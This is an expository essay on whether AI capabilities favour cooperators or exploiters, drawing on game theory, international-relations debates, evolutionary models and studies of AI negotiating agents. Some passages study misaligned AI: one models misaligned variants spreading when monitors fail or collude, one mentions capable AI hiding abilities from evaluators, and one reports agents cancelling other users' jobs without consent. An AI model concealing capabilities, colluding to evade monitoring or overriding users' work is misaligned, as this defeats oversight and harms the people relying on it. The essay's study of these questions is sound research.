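Suppose two firms earn 10 each. A negotiating tool helps a firm find better deals, which earn each firm 1 more, and make better threats, which take 3 from the other firm. If only one firm has the tool, that firm earns 14 and the other earns 8, so the tool looks mainly coercive. If both have it, the threats cancel and each earns 12.

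This calculation assumes that both firms make threats. If both have the tool but one is a cooperator that refuses to threaten, the cooperator earns 9 and the exploiter 15. For the harms to cancel, the cooperator must threaten back or use the tool to resist. Learning to make convincing threats doesn't necessarily make an agent better at withstanding them, whereas chess players train attack and defence together. The argument is therefore weaker for a cooperator facing an exploiter, the case we care about here, than for two rivals who both coerce.

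Some coercive skills don't cancel out even when both rivals have them. In the game of chicken, if both drivers can commit to going straight and do so at the same moment, they crash.

Dafoe and colleagues also argue from history that larger cooperative structures have tended to outlast smaller parasitic ones, from single cells to animals and from tribes to states. But they say that competition between groups has been one of the greatest drivers of cooperative skill. Many states grew by conquest, so we can't tell from this history how much they gained by cooperating well and how much by coercing well.

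### When conflict destroys things

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the argument works best when coercion only moves wealth around. Suppose each firm's threats also force the other to spend 2 on lawyers and security. If both firms have the tool, each earns 10, the same as if the tool didn't exist. If they have to spend more than 2, both are worse off than they would be without the tool. Each firm still wants it, because a firm gains 4 by being the only one to have it and 4 by getting it when the other firm already has it.

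They reply that the world has not seen more destruction since the invention of nuclear weapons, because deterrence makes leaders who have them more careful with each other. This is some evidence that deterrence works, but it can't rule out a small yearly risk of a very large disaster. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would still have had a 47% chance of avoiding one for the 75 years from 1945 to 2020.

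Deterrence also costs money even when it works. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both have to pay for their weapons, even though equal arsenals may give neither an advantage in battle. The states do best when defence is much easier than attack, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large arsenals to deter each other and any wars are long and destructive. When attack is far easier, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive, so the states do somewhat better than when attack has a moderate advantage.

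Equal improvements don't always cancel on the battlefield either. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides' investments grow in the same proportion. In its models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, this growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The attacker initially gets better at finding gaps in the defence, but eventually the defender covers nearly everything and few gaps are left.

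In a simple version of the cyber case, a program has 100 unknown flaws, and the attacker and defender each find any given flaw independently with the same probability p. The attacker can use the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, so it expects to have 100 × p(1 − p) usable flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 21 |
| 50% | 25 |
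| 70% | 21 |
| 90% | 9 |

If an AI tool raises the share of flaws each side finds from 10% to 50%, the attacker ends up with nearly three times as many usable flaws, even though neither side has become more skilled relative to the other. Raising both shares from 50% to 90% brings the number of usable flaws back to its original level. A funder would need to know what share each side finds now, which could differ between a bank and a village school.

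In some models, the defender does not end up ahead. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models cybersecurity in which attackers can use AI both to attack directly and to wear down the defender's AI. Before anyone has invested, a unit of defensive AI may do more good than a unit of offensive AI does harm. But as the defender invests more, the attacker has more to wear down, so the defender's initial advantage can shrink.

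### Unequal access and Project Deal

The cancellation argument only covers improvements that are broadly distributed, and access to AI agents may not be. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run at once. So two sides that both have a capability may still have very unequal access to it. One person might have a single agent looking for a better phone contract while the phone company has thousands looking for customers who won't leave. The paper also counts an agent's disposition as part of its quality, which would mix disposition with capability, and we are trying to keep those separate.

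The clearest evidence on unequal agents in a real market is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. In December 2025, Claude interviewed them about which belongings they would sell, what they wanted to buy, their prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for a Claude agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

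Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one run was real, and it was one of the all-Opus runs. Participants learned which one after they had answered a survey. In the real run, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

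The table compares having Opus with having Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
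| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for the same seller's broken bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic estimates for the same item, so much of it probably comes from the pairs trading different items.

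The price estimates fit the cancellation argument well. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the seller's gain of $2.68 and the buyer's gain of $2.45 nearly cancel, and the price rises by only 23 cents. However, this calculation assumes that each side gains the same amount from Opus whichever model the other side uses, which was far from true in Liang and Xu's negotiations.

There is less evidence that using Opus benefited the group as a whole. Opus users made about two more deals each than Haiku users, but they may have taken some of those deals from other people. The real run, with only Opus agents, had 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged 199, even though two of them included Haiku agents.

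People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both parties, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. If people can't tell that their agent is worse, they have little reason to pay for a better one, and the gap may last.

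Project Deal doesn't show whether stronger models favor cooperators, because the agents differed in strength and not in disposition. An extra $2.68 could have gone to a generous seller or a greedy one. The instructions came closest to testing disposition. One participant wanted to seem nice and not like a haggler, while another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions did not significantly affect the chance of selling, what buyers paid or, after accounting for asking prices, what sellers received.

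But participants chose their own instructions, they were trading with colleagues, and someone who haggles hard isn't necessarily an exploiter. A better test would randomly assign both the model and the disposition. Some agents would be told to deal honestly with honest partners, and others to mislead a partner whenever it was profitable. The experimenters could then calculate all three gains for each group.

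*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence from several studies that worse-equipped agents predictably lose in negotiations. It discusses remedies that include giving everyone a basic agent and using credentials to match agents with others of similar capability. Matching would stop a stronger agent from getting its solo gain at a weaker one's expense. But it would not separate cooperators from exploiters, so an exploiter could still meet a cooperator of equal strength.

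### Delay before rivals catch up

Even a capability that eventually reaches everyone usually reaches some people first. In the earlier example of skill at checking claims, assume the skill is in use for ten years and each payoff covers one year. Once both sides have it, the cooperator gets 1 more per year than if the skill had never existed, and the exploiter gets 1 less. If the exploiter has the skill alone for the first k years, it gains 1 in each of those years and loses 1 in each of the rest, for a total of 2k − 10. So the exploiter comes out ahead if its head start is longer than five years, even though the skill favors the cooperator once both have it. If the cooperator has the head start instead, it gains a total of 10 + k, and the exploiter loses 10 + 2k.

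Cyber defence may already have this problem. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations that trail the leading firms. Leading firms will pay heavily for the best defences, but attackers with AI can turn to organisations that still rely on human defenders. There are already more vulnerabilities than attackers can exploit, so a tool that increases their capacity could do damage without finding any new ones.

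A lead can also be useful if responsible developers have it and use the time to prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that this preparation may fail where a capability inherently favors attack. For example, someone with an excellent model of proteins may not be able to find a cure for a toxin that someone else designed with a weaker model. The lead can also disappear if the technology approaches a ceiling, since those behind will then catch up whatever the leaders do.

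### When everyone has an agent

The cancellation argument also requires cooperative gains to add up when many agents have them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests what happens when every user has a capable agent and the users have to share something. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers' agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers' agents need to get bug fixes tested and merged before a deadline. In a third, patients' agents try to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The paper also compares these teams with a single coordinator serving all the users. Scores are percentages of the best achievable result, except for the clinic, where they are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who made way.

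| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent each | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In a fourth environment, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

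Larger teams often did worse because many agents did nothing. In the computing environment, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The more active GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so taking from another user sometimes helped the group.

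A communication channel, which Dafoe and colleagues list among the cooperative capabilities, had mixed effects. Without one, Opus 5 teams reached only 7% of the best result in the computing environment. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81%) than with them (70%), perhaps because they could already share information through patient notes.

Most of the shortfall in the clinic wasn't due to a lack of ability. After Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call, the Opus 5 teams' score rose to 95%. In the computing environment, adding an agent to lead the team and rank jobs by value was enough for teams of four and eight to beat the coordinator.

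Paliskara and colleagues found that a group of capable agents isn't automatically a capable group. They compared giving everyone an agent with having one agent serve everybody. This doesn't measure the shared gain, which would require a comparison with a world where nobody has an agent, so the result doesn't show that people are worse off when everyone has one. They also didn't try giving agents to only some of the users, which would be needed to measure the solo and catch-up gains.

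Giving everyone the same information sometimes makes everyone worse off. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. With one added sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. The people benefited from thinking differently from the agents, and they would lose that advantage if they let the same model choose for them.

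### No interaction and failed bargaining

In all four situations so far, the cooperator and the exploiter deal with each other. We could instead compare each outcome with what the cooperator would get if they had never met, say 3.5. When both are skilled at checking claims, the cooperator gets 3, which is 1 more than if neither were skilled but 0.5 less than if they had never met.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, separates two baselines. The no-interaction baseline is what a party would have without the other party, and the disagreement point is what it gets if they meet but bargaining fails. A party would refuse an agreement that left it worse off than its disagreement point, but an agreement doesn't have to leave either party above its no-interaction baseline.

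A protection racket shows the difference between measuring from the disagreement point and measuring from the no-interaction baseline. A shopkeeper earns 100 a week until a gang threatens to smash the shop, which would leave the shopkeeper with 40. They agree on a payment of 50. The shopkeeper keeps 50, which is 10 above the disagreement point and 50 below the no-interaction baseline. Now suppose the gang learns to do more damage, which would leave the shopkeeper with only 20, and raises its price to 70. The shopkeeper keeps 30, which is still 10 above the disagreement point, so by that measure the gang's new skill has done the shopkeeper no harm.

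Mohseni applies this to people and advanced AI. In his model, people who control a share x of the world's resources get a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive those resources are when people use them. Before AI, people control all the resources and s is 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before. But if bargaining fails, they lose a fraction of their old payoff, through conflict or because the AI outbids them for land and energy. If that fraction is half, their disagreement point (their payoff without a deal) is about 0.32.

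Suppose the AI doesn't care about people but needs them to have a tenth of all resources to keep their labour and institutions going. That share gives people a payoff of about 0.33. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will offer them little more than this, and they will accept because it is slightly better than 0.32. Both sides prefer this peaceful agreement to conflict, but it leaves people with only about half of what they had before AI.

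In Mohseni's model, an agreement can leave people and an AI that doesn't care about them both better off than without each other only if the AI would lose a larger share of its output without people than the share of resources people need. With the numbers above, the AI would have to lose more than a quarter of its output. Greater capability alone doesn't change this condition, because a more capable AI gains more from human help but also produces more without it. Mohseni worries that more capable AI will also need people less, but this is an assumption of his argument, not a result of the model.

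The no-interaction baseline can be ambiguous. Without people, nobody would have built the AI, so one could say its baseline is zero and it gains from any arrangement. Mohseni instead uses what the AI could produce now if it had all the resources and no human help. A similar choice arises for an exploiter that learned its skills by practising on cooperators.

### What would have happened anyway

A funder has to compare the world with the grant to the world without it. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks whether the work in each research area is "likely to be done anyway", and prioritizes improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would be unlikely without its support. *Cooperative AI*, a beginner's guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that others are already developing the capabilities useful for both cooperation and manipulation. On that view, the field should study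 these capabilities as they emerge and try to influence which uses come first.

Suppose a grant gives cooperators and exploiters the skill of checking claims two years before both would have had it anyway. Its effect depends on which of them, if either, would have had the skill during those two years without the grant.

| Who would have had the skill without the grant | Effect on the cooperator | Effect on the exploiter |
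|---|---|---|
| Neither | +2 | −2 |
| Only the exploiter | +2 | −4 |
| Only the cooperator | −2 | +4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The grant pays for the same research in every row and leads to the same final situation. It helps the cooperator if nobody or only the exploiter was about to get the skill, and helps the exploiter if only the cooperator was about to get it. To know which row applies, the funder has to forecast what AI companies and their customers would do without the grant. Experiments on the skill itself can't settle that.

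## Absolute gain and relative gain

We can measure a capability's benefit to cooperators as an absolute gain or a relative gain. Suppose a tool raises a cooperator's payoff from 1 to 2 and an exploiter's from 10 to 12. The cooperator's absolute gain is 1 and the exploiter's is 2, so both are better off. The cooperator's relative gain, which is its own gain minus the exploiter's, is −1.

We measure relative gain as a difference rather than a ratio, because a ratio is only meaningful if payoffs have a true zero, and in most games they don't. In our example, the cooperator's payoff doubled, from 1 to 2, and the exploiter's rose by only 20%, from 10 to 12, which seems to favor the cooperator. If we add 10 to every payoff, no player has a reason to choose differently, but the cooperator's payoff now rises by 9%, from 11 to 12, and the exploiter's by 10%, from 20 to 22. The difference between their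 gains is −1 in both cases. We use ratios only where agents grow in proportion to something with a true zero, such as money or computing power.

### Comparing one agent's payoff with another's

The difference still depends on the unit. Payoffs describe how one player ranks outcomes and gambles, and multiplying all of that player's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change its choices or the game's equilibria. If we divide the exploiter's payoffs by 4, its gain falls from 2 to 0.5. The cooperator then has a relative gain of 0.5, although neither agent would act differently.

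Mohseni runs into this problem when measuring how much an AI cares about people. In his model, the AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its output towards its own goal plus α times the human payoff. An AI with α = 0.9 would give up 9 units of output to raise the human payoff by 1. If we measured output in units a thousand times smaller, the same AI would give up 9,000 units, which makes α about 0.9999. Mohseni accepts that a figure like 0.9 means nothing until the units are chosen, and he mostly sticks to qualitative claims about alignment.

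Sometimes gains have an obvious common unit. Two firms both count profits in dollars, though a dollar may matter more to one owner than to the other. For the games here, we keep assuming that a point is worth the same to everyone.

We can tell whether each agent gained or lost in absolute terms without comparing agents, so we don't need a common unit. If cooperators gain and exploiters lose, the cooperators also gain relative to the exploiters, whatever the units.

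We can even rank two tools that help both sides by comparing the ratio of the cooperator's gain to the exploiter's. Suppose tool A gives the cooperator 2 and the exploiter 1, while tool B gives them 6 and 4. The ratio is 2 for tool A and 1.5 for tool B. Changing the exploiter's unit multiplies both ratios by the same number, so tool A's ratio is always higher. A ranking by relative gain, however, can reverse when the unit changes. The cooperator's relative gain is 1 with tool A and 2 with tool B, but if a new unit doubles the exploiter's payoffs, it becomes 0 with tool A and −2 with tool B. So a funder without a common unit often can't say whether a tool favors cooperators, but may be able to say which of two tools favors them more.

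### Gaining and falling behind

The two measures give different results in Gauthier's model. In that model, p is the chance that two cooperators (Gauthier's constrained maximizers) recognize each other and cooperate, and q is the chance that an exploiter takes advantage of a cooperator it meets. When half the population are cooperators, cooperators expect a payoff of 1 + p − q/2 and exploiters expect 1 + 2q.

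Suppose a better mind-reading tool raises p from 0.4 to 0.8 and q from 0.1 to 0.4. Cooperators find each other more often, but exploiters also use the tool to work out which partners are trusting and how to reassure them.

| | Before the tool | After the tool | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1.35 | 1.60 | +0.25 |
| Exploiter | 1.20 | 1.80 | +0.60 |

Cooperators are better off, but they had a lead of 0.15 and now trail by 0.20. Their relative gain is −0.35.

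In this population, cooperators gain in absolute terms if p rises by more than half as much as q, but they gain relative to exploiters only if p rises by more than 2.5 times as much as q. Here p rose by 0.4 and q by 0.3, or about 1.3 times as much, so cooperators gained in absolute terms but lost ground to exploiters.

Absolute and relative gain can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose everyone has the tool, and then a new privacy setting makes all agents harder to read, lowering p to 0.6 and q to 0.1. Cooperators drop from 1.60 to 1.55 and exploiters from 1.80 to 1.20, so cooperators lose 0.05 but regain the lead.

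If these agents meet once and nothing else depends on the result, a cooperator should prefer 1.60 with the mind-reading tool to 1.35 without it and ignore what exploiters get. But suppose developers copy whichever agents earn the most. Without the tool, a population that starts at half cooperators is above the 20% tipping point and drifts towards all cooperators, where each agent earns 1.80. With the tool, p is only twice q and exploiters do better in every mixed population, so the population drifts towards all exploiters, where each agent earns 1. That is 0.80 less than without the tool, even though the tool initially gave each cooperator an extra 0.25.

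### States that fear each other's gains

Political scientists long debated when relative gains matter to states. Neoliberal institutionalists held that states mainly pursue their own absolute gains and that international institutions can help them cooperate. Realists replied that no world government protects states from their neighbours, so each state has to worry that a partner who gains more from cooperating will later use that advantage against it.

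Grieco (1988) made the realist case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, arguing that the institutionalists claimed to start from the realist picture of a world without government but misunderstood how much such a world discourages cooperation. He criticized one of them, Arthur Stein, for claiming to build on realism while assuming that states care only about their own returns.

We can express the realist worry as a number, k. Suppose a state subtracts k times its partner's lead from its own gain, or adds k times its own lead if it comes out ahead. If a trade deal is worth 2 to one state and 4 to the other, the first state refuses whenever k is above 1. Even a deal with equal gains becomes harder to sustain, because cheating would put the cheater ahead. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used so far, players could sustain cooperation if the chance of another round was at least 1/2.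 If k is 1, a successful defection is worth 10 instead of 5 (the 5 points plus a lead of 5), so the chance of another round has to be at least 7/9, or about 78%.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Suppose a state compares its gain with the average gain of all the others, and the same deal is worth 2 to it and 4 to its partner.

| Number of states | Average gain of the others | The state's gain compared with that average |
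|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.33 | +0.67 |
| 10 | 0.44 | +1.56 |

If there are ten states, a state that rejects the deal gives up a lead over eight others to avoid falling behind its partner. This comparison assumes that the state fears all the others equally. If only its partner is likely to invade, its lead over the other eight is irrelevant.

In the exchange *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist arguments instead of confronting them. Snidal defended his result and added a proof that didn't rely on the assumptions Grieco had questioned.

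Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained states' behaviour by the constraints they face, whereas both camps had explained it by what states want. His model reproduces many of the differences between the two theories as special cases.

Suppose two states have 10 units each, and each cares only about how much it ends up with. A deal would raise one to 12 and the other to 14. Whichever state is richer can conquer the other and take everything, losing c in the war. If they are equal, each has an even chance of winning, so attacking isn't worthwhile. After the deal, the state with 14 could attack and end up with 26 − c, which is more than 14 if c is below 12. The other state would then end up with nothing, so it refuses the deal. If c is above 12, it accepts. Its preferences are the same in both cases, but it acts as if it cared about relative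 gains only when c is below 12.

A political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), compares Powell's argument to how economists treat firms. Economists assume that a firm maximizes profit whether it is a monopoly or has many competitors, and they explain its behaviour by the market it is in. In the same way, a state's concern about relative gains needs explaining, perhaps by how easy it is to attack. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains.

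The post also makes the more radical argument, credited partly to R. Harrison Wagner, that all gains are relative, because anything important enough to fight over can be divided and a larger share for one side is a smaller share for the other. When China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their border in 1993, India got less than it wanted, and later goodwill doesn't change that. The argument is right about the land itself, but the post sets aside the benefits that follow from an agreement as "dividends", and those are often the reason to agree. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players' combined payoff can be 2, 5 or 6, so we learn something from each player's own gain as well as from the gap between them.

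Powell's approach seems the most useful for judging capabilities. We only need to find out whether an agent that gets ahead can later use its lead to take something from the others, not how envious the agent is.

### Copies instead of conquest

An agent can also fall behind without anyone attacking it, if its rivals leave more copies of themselves. Evolution can then favor agents that harm others even when this also harms themselves. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of one rival's points. In a group of two, it gets ahead because it loses 1 point and its rival loses 3. In a group of ten, it falls behind because it loses 1 point while the other nine lose an average of a third of a point each.

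*Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) studies this effect among small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries, which can accept a peaceful division or fight. Players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject more of the peaceful divisions than players in a Nash equilibrium. As in Snidal's argument, relative gains matter most when there are few rivals.

*Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) gives a more exact account of when a strategy spreads. In its model, the population always has N members. At each step, one member reproduces and its copy replaces a randomly chosen member. Members with higher fitness are more likely to reproduce, and fitness is 1 − w plus w times the member's average payoff. If w is small, selection is weak and luck matters more than payoffs.

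Eventually one strategy takes over. A single newcomer whose strategy made no difference would do so with probability 1/N, so we can test whether selection favors a strategy in two ways:

- The chance test compares a newcomer's probability of taking over with 1/N. This is the test that Nowak and colleagues use.
- The rival test compares it with the probability that a single member using the old strategy would take over a population using the new one.

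The chance test compares a strategy with a fixed baseline, so it resembles absolute gain. The rival test resembles relative gain. Suppose the newcomers are team players, who do well only with each other, and the existing members are loners. Each row shows one strategy's payoffs.

| | Meets a team player | Meets a loner |
|---|---|---|
| Team player | a = 5 | b = 0 |
| Loner | c = 2 | d = 2 |

In a large population under weak selection, a team player passes the chance test if a + 2b > c + 2d. It fails here because 5 is less than 6. It passes the rival test if a + b > c + d, which holds here because 5 is greater than 4. In a population of 100 with w = 0.001, a single team player takes over about 0.98% of the time and a single loner about 0.94%. Both rates are below the 1% expected from luck alone, but the team player's is higher.

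The chance test compares what team players and loners earn when a third of the population are team players, and the rival test compares them when half are. Team players earn more than loners only when they are more than 40% of the population, so they pass only the rival test. The chance test uses a smaller share because a newcomer has to survive the early period, when there are few others like it.

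If new agents of both kinds occasionally appear, the rival test predicts which strategy the population will use more of the time. In this example, the population consists entirely of team players slightly more than half the time. But the chance test is more useful to a funder who wants to release one cooperative agent into a market of loners.

Nowak and colleagues apply their condition to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one used here. They compare an agent that always defects with tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. In a large population, tit-for-tat passes the chance test if games last more than 3 rounds on average, and the rival test if they last more than 2.5. The threshold for the chance test rises to 6.75 rounds in a population of four and 10.5 in a population of three, because a cooperator that helps one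 of very few competitors puts itself at a serious disadvantage. Tit-for-tat can also have trouble spreading in very large populations unless selection is extremely weak, since a lone cooperator among many defectors will probably disappear before other cooperators appear. Nowak and colleagues therefore find that cooperation starts most easily in populations of intermediate size.

In Gauthier's model, cooperators pass the chance test if p is more than 3 times q and the rival test if it is more than 2.5 times q. Before the mind-reading tool, p was 4 times q, so they passed both. Afterwards it was 2 times q, so they failed both, even though the tool had raised their payoffs. If the tool had only given everyone an extra point, neither test's result would have changed.

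### When misaligned AI variants spread

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so a version that gains more resources may also become more common. Mohseni works out when this would favor AI that doesn't care about people. His model has aligned variants, which leave people a share of the resources, and misaligned variants, which leave them nothing. Each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Monitors catch some of the misaligned variants and take away part of what they have. Misaligned variants spread if

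chance of being caught × share taken away < share that aligned variants leave to people.

Suppose aligned variants leave 20% of their resources to people and keep 80%. Monitors catch misaligned variants half the time and take 30% of their resources when they do, so misaligned variants keep 85% on average. They then grow about 6% faster per round than aligned variants and would go from 1% of the population to half in about 76 rounds. If the monitors took 60% instead, misaligned variants would keep 70% on average and would die out.

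Under this condition, if aligned variants left people 40% instead of 20%, people would be better off for a while, but a 30% average loss would no longer be enough to stop misaligned variants from spreading. The more an aligned AI leaves for people, the more protection it needs from competitors that leave less.

The monitors may be AI systems from the same population. If misaligned monitors never report anyone, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. With an initial average loss of 30%, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than a third of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population. He also expects detection to become harder as AI becomes more capable, because a capable AI may hide its abilities from evaluators who would otherwise halt it.

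Relative gain here has to be a ratio. If a new capability doubles every variant's resources, misaligned variants gain more in absolute terms than aligned ones because they started with more. The gap doubles, but the misaligned variants still grow only 6% faster than the aligned ones, so the capability doesn't help them spread.

People could also reward aligned variants instead of punishing the others. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), human control can produce an aligned AI population, but once control ends, alignment lasts only if it continues to bring a reproductive advantage. The paper concludes that people must keep offering benefits that specifically favor aligned systems. In the example above, an extra 6% given only to aligned variants would raise them to 86%, just above the 85% that misaligned variants keep. If every variant got the same 6%, aligned variants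 would have the same absolute gain but no protection, because misaligned variants would rise to 91% and continue to spread.

All of this depends on whether variants that keep more resources spread faster. Developers might prefer to copy models that treat customers well, and customers might leave those that don't. Mohseni counts such losses as sanctions, so they don't refute the condition, but they could make the average loss much larger than one would expect from formal monitoring.

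### Which measure fits

Absolute gain is the right measure for a single exchange between agents who will not compete afterwards. A cooperator that turned down an extra 0.25 because an exploiter would get 0.60 would lose the 0.25 and gain nothing in return. Absolute gain is also the right measure for a long relationship in which neither side can use a lead to attack, gain market share or make more copies of itself.

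Relative gain matters when agents compete for something in fixed supply. Suppose a cooperator and an exploiter spend everything they earn on computing time, and each gets a share in proportion to what it spends. Before the mind-reading tool, the cooperator earned 1.35 and the exploiter 1.20, so the cooperator got 53% of the computing time. With the tool, the cooperator earns 1.60 and the exploiter 1.80, so the cooperator's share falls to 47%. If the cooperator needs computing time, its absolute gain in money is misleading.

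That example also suggests why a funder shouldn't value relative gain for its own sake. A tool that took 1 point from every cooperator and 10 from every exploiter would give the cooperators a relative gain of 9 but leave everyone worse off. It could be worth having only if the cooperators' stronger position later led to gains that made up for the loss.

Many capabilities fall between these cases, because agents trade now and developers decide later which ones to copy. The right measure then depends on how soon they decide. Suppose a developer starts with a cooperator in Gauthier's model and nobody changes any agent's disposition for the first T years. During that time, the mind-reading tool gives the developer an extra 0.25 a year. Then everyone switches to whichever disposition is doing best, and the population settles immediately. From then on, the developer's agent earns 1 a year with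 the tool instead of 1.80 without it, a loss of 0.80 a year. Over ten years, the developer benefits from the tool only if T is more than about 7.6, and developers replace AI agents far more often than that.

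## Fewer failed bargains as the benefit

Absolute and relative gain both depend on how much each side gets, but a third measure does not. By this measure, a capability is good if it reduces how often people miss agreements that all of them would have preferred to what happened instead. Wars, strikes and lawsuits are the usual examples of missed agreements, because both sides lose something by fighting and could often have reached the same result without it.

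### Why rational parties fail to agree

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when they know that fighting is costly. In one of his examples, two players divide $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100, so each expects $30. Any split that gives each player more than $30 is therefore better for both than fighting. Fighting leaves them with a total of $60, so an agreement saves $40.

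Fearon proves that agreements both sides prefer to war exist whenever fighting is costly, neither side likes gambling, and they can divide the prize as finely as they want. So the lack of a world government to stop states from fighting doesn't explain why they reject the better deal, and neither does each state's expectation of profiting from the war. Fearon thinks the two main reasons are that the parties have private information they would gain by misrepresenting, or that they can't bind themselves to keep their promises.

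To see how private information leads to a fight, suppose one player makes a single final offer to a responder who is either weak, with a 50% chance of winning a fight, or strong, with an 80% chance. Only the responder knows which. A weak responder will settle for $30 and a strong one for $60. Offering $60 always avoids a fight and leaves the proposer with $40. Offering $30 leaves the proposer with $70 if the responder is weak, but a strong responder fights, and then the proposer expects to gain nothing (20% of $100, minus $20). If the proposer thinks the responder is 80% likely to be weak, the low offer is worth $56 on average, so a rational proposer makes it and accepts a one-in-five chance of a fight.

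A strong responder could announce its strength, but a weak one would gain $30 by making the same announcement, so the proposer has no reason to believe either. Fearon doesn't accept ignorance alone as an explanation for failed bargains because the parties could talk. An explanation must also show why talking doesn't help.

Promises can fail even when both sides have full information. Suppose two states share land that yields 100 a year. A war now would permanently destroy a fifth of the yield and give each state an even chance of taking the rest, so each expects 40 a year from fighting. But one state is growing, and from next year its chance of winning will be 80%. It will then expect 64 a year from war and accept no less in a deal. If the declining state waits, it gets at most 100 this year and 36 in each later year. If it looks more than 16 years ahead, it does better by attacking now.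 Both states would prefer 50 a year each, forever, to a war now, but the growing state would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down in this way when the shift in power is worth more than what war would destroy. Here the shift is worth 24 a year and war destroys 20. If the growing state's chance of winning rose to only 70%, the shift would be worth 16, and the declining state would wait.

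Fearon also considered whether bargains fail because the thing in dispute, such as a throne, cannot be divided. He found this explanation less convincing, since the parties can usually pay each other or take turns, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell goes further and argues that these disputes, too, are a problem of keeping promises. If a war gives each side an even chance at the throne, a coin toss gives them the same chance without the damage. They fight instead because the loser of the toss might not accept the result.

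The cause of failed bargains matters when choosing which capability to develop. A way to prove one's strength helps when the problem is private information, and a way to bind oneself helps when the problem is promises that others can't trust. Dafoe and colleagues describe both problems in pandemic planning, where governments must be honest about outbreaks and keep agreements to share supplies during a crisis. Better information may not be enough. Powell thinks private information explains long wars poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims.

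### The share of the surplus lost

The surplus is how much more the parties get in total from the best available agreement than they would get if bargaining failed. The measure is then

share lost = 1 − (total gain achieved ÷ total gain available).

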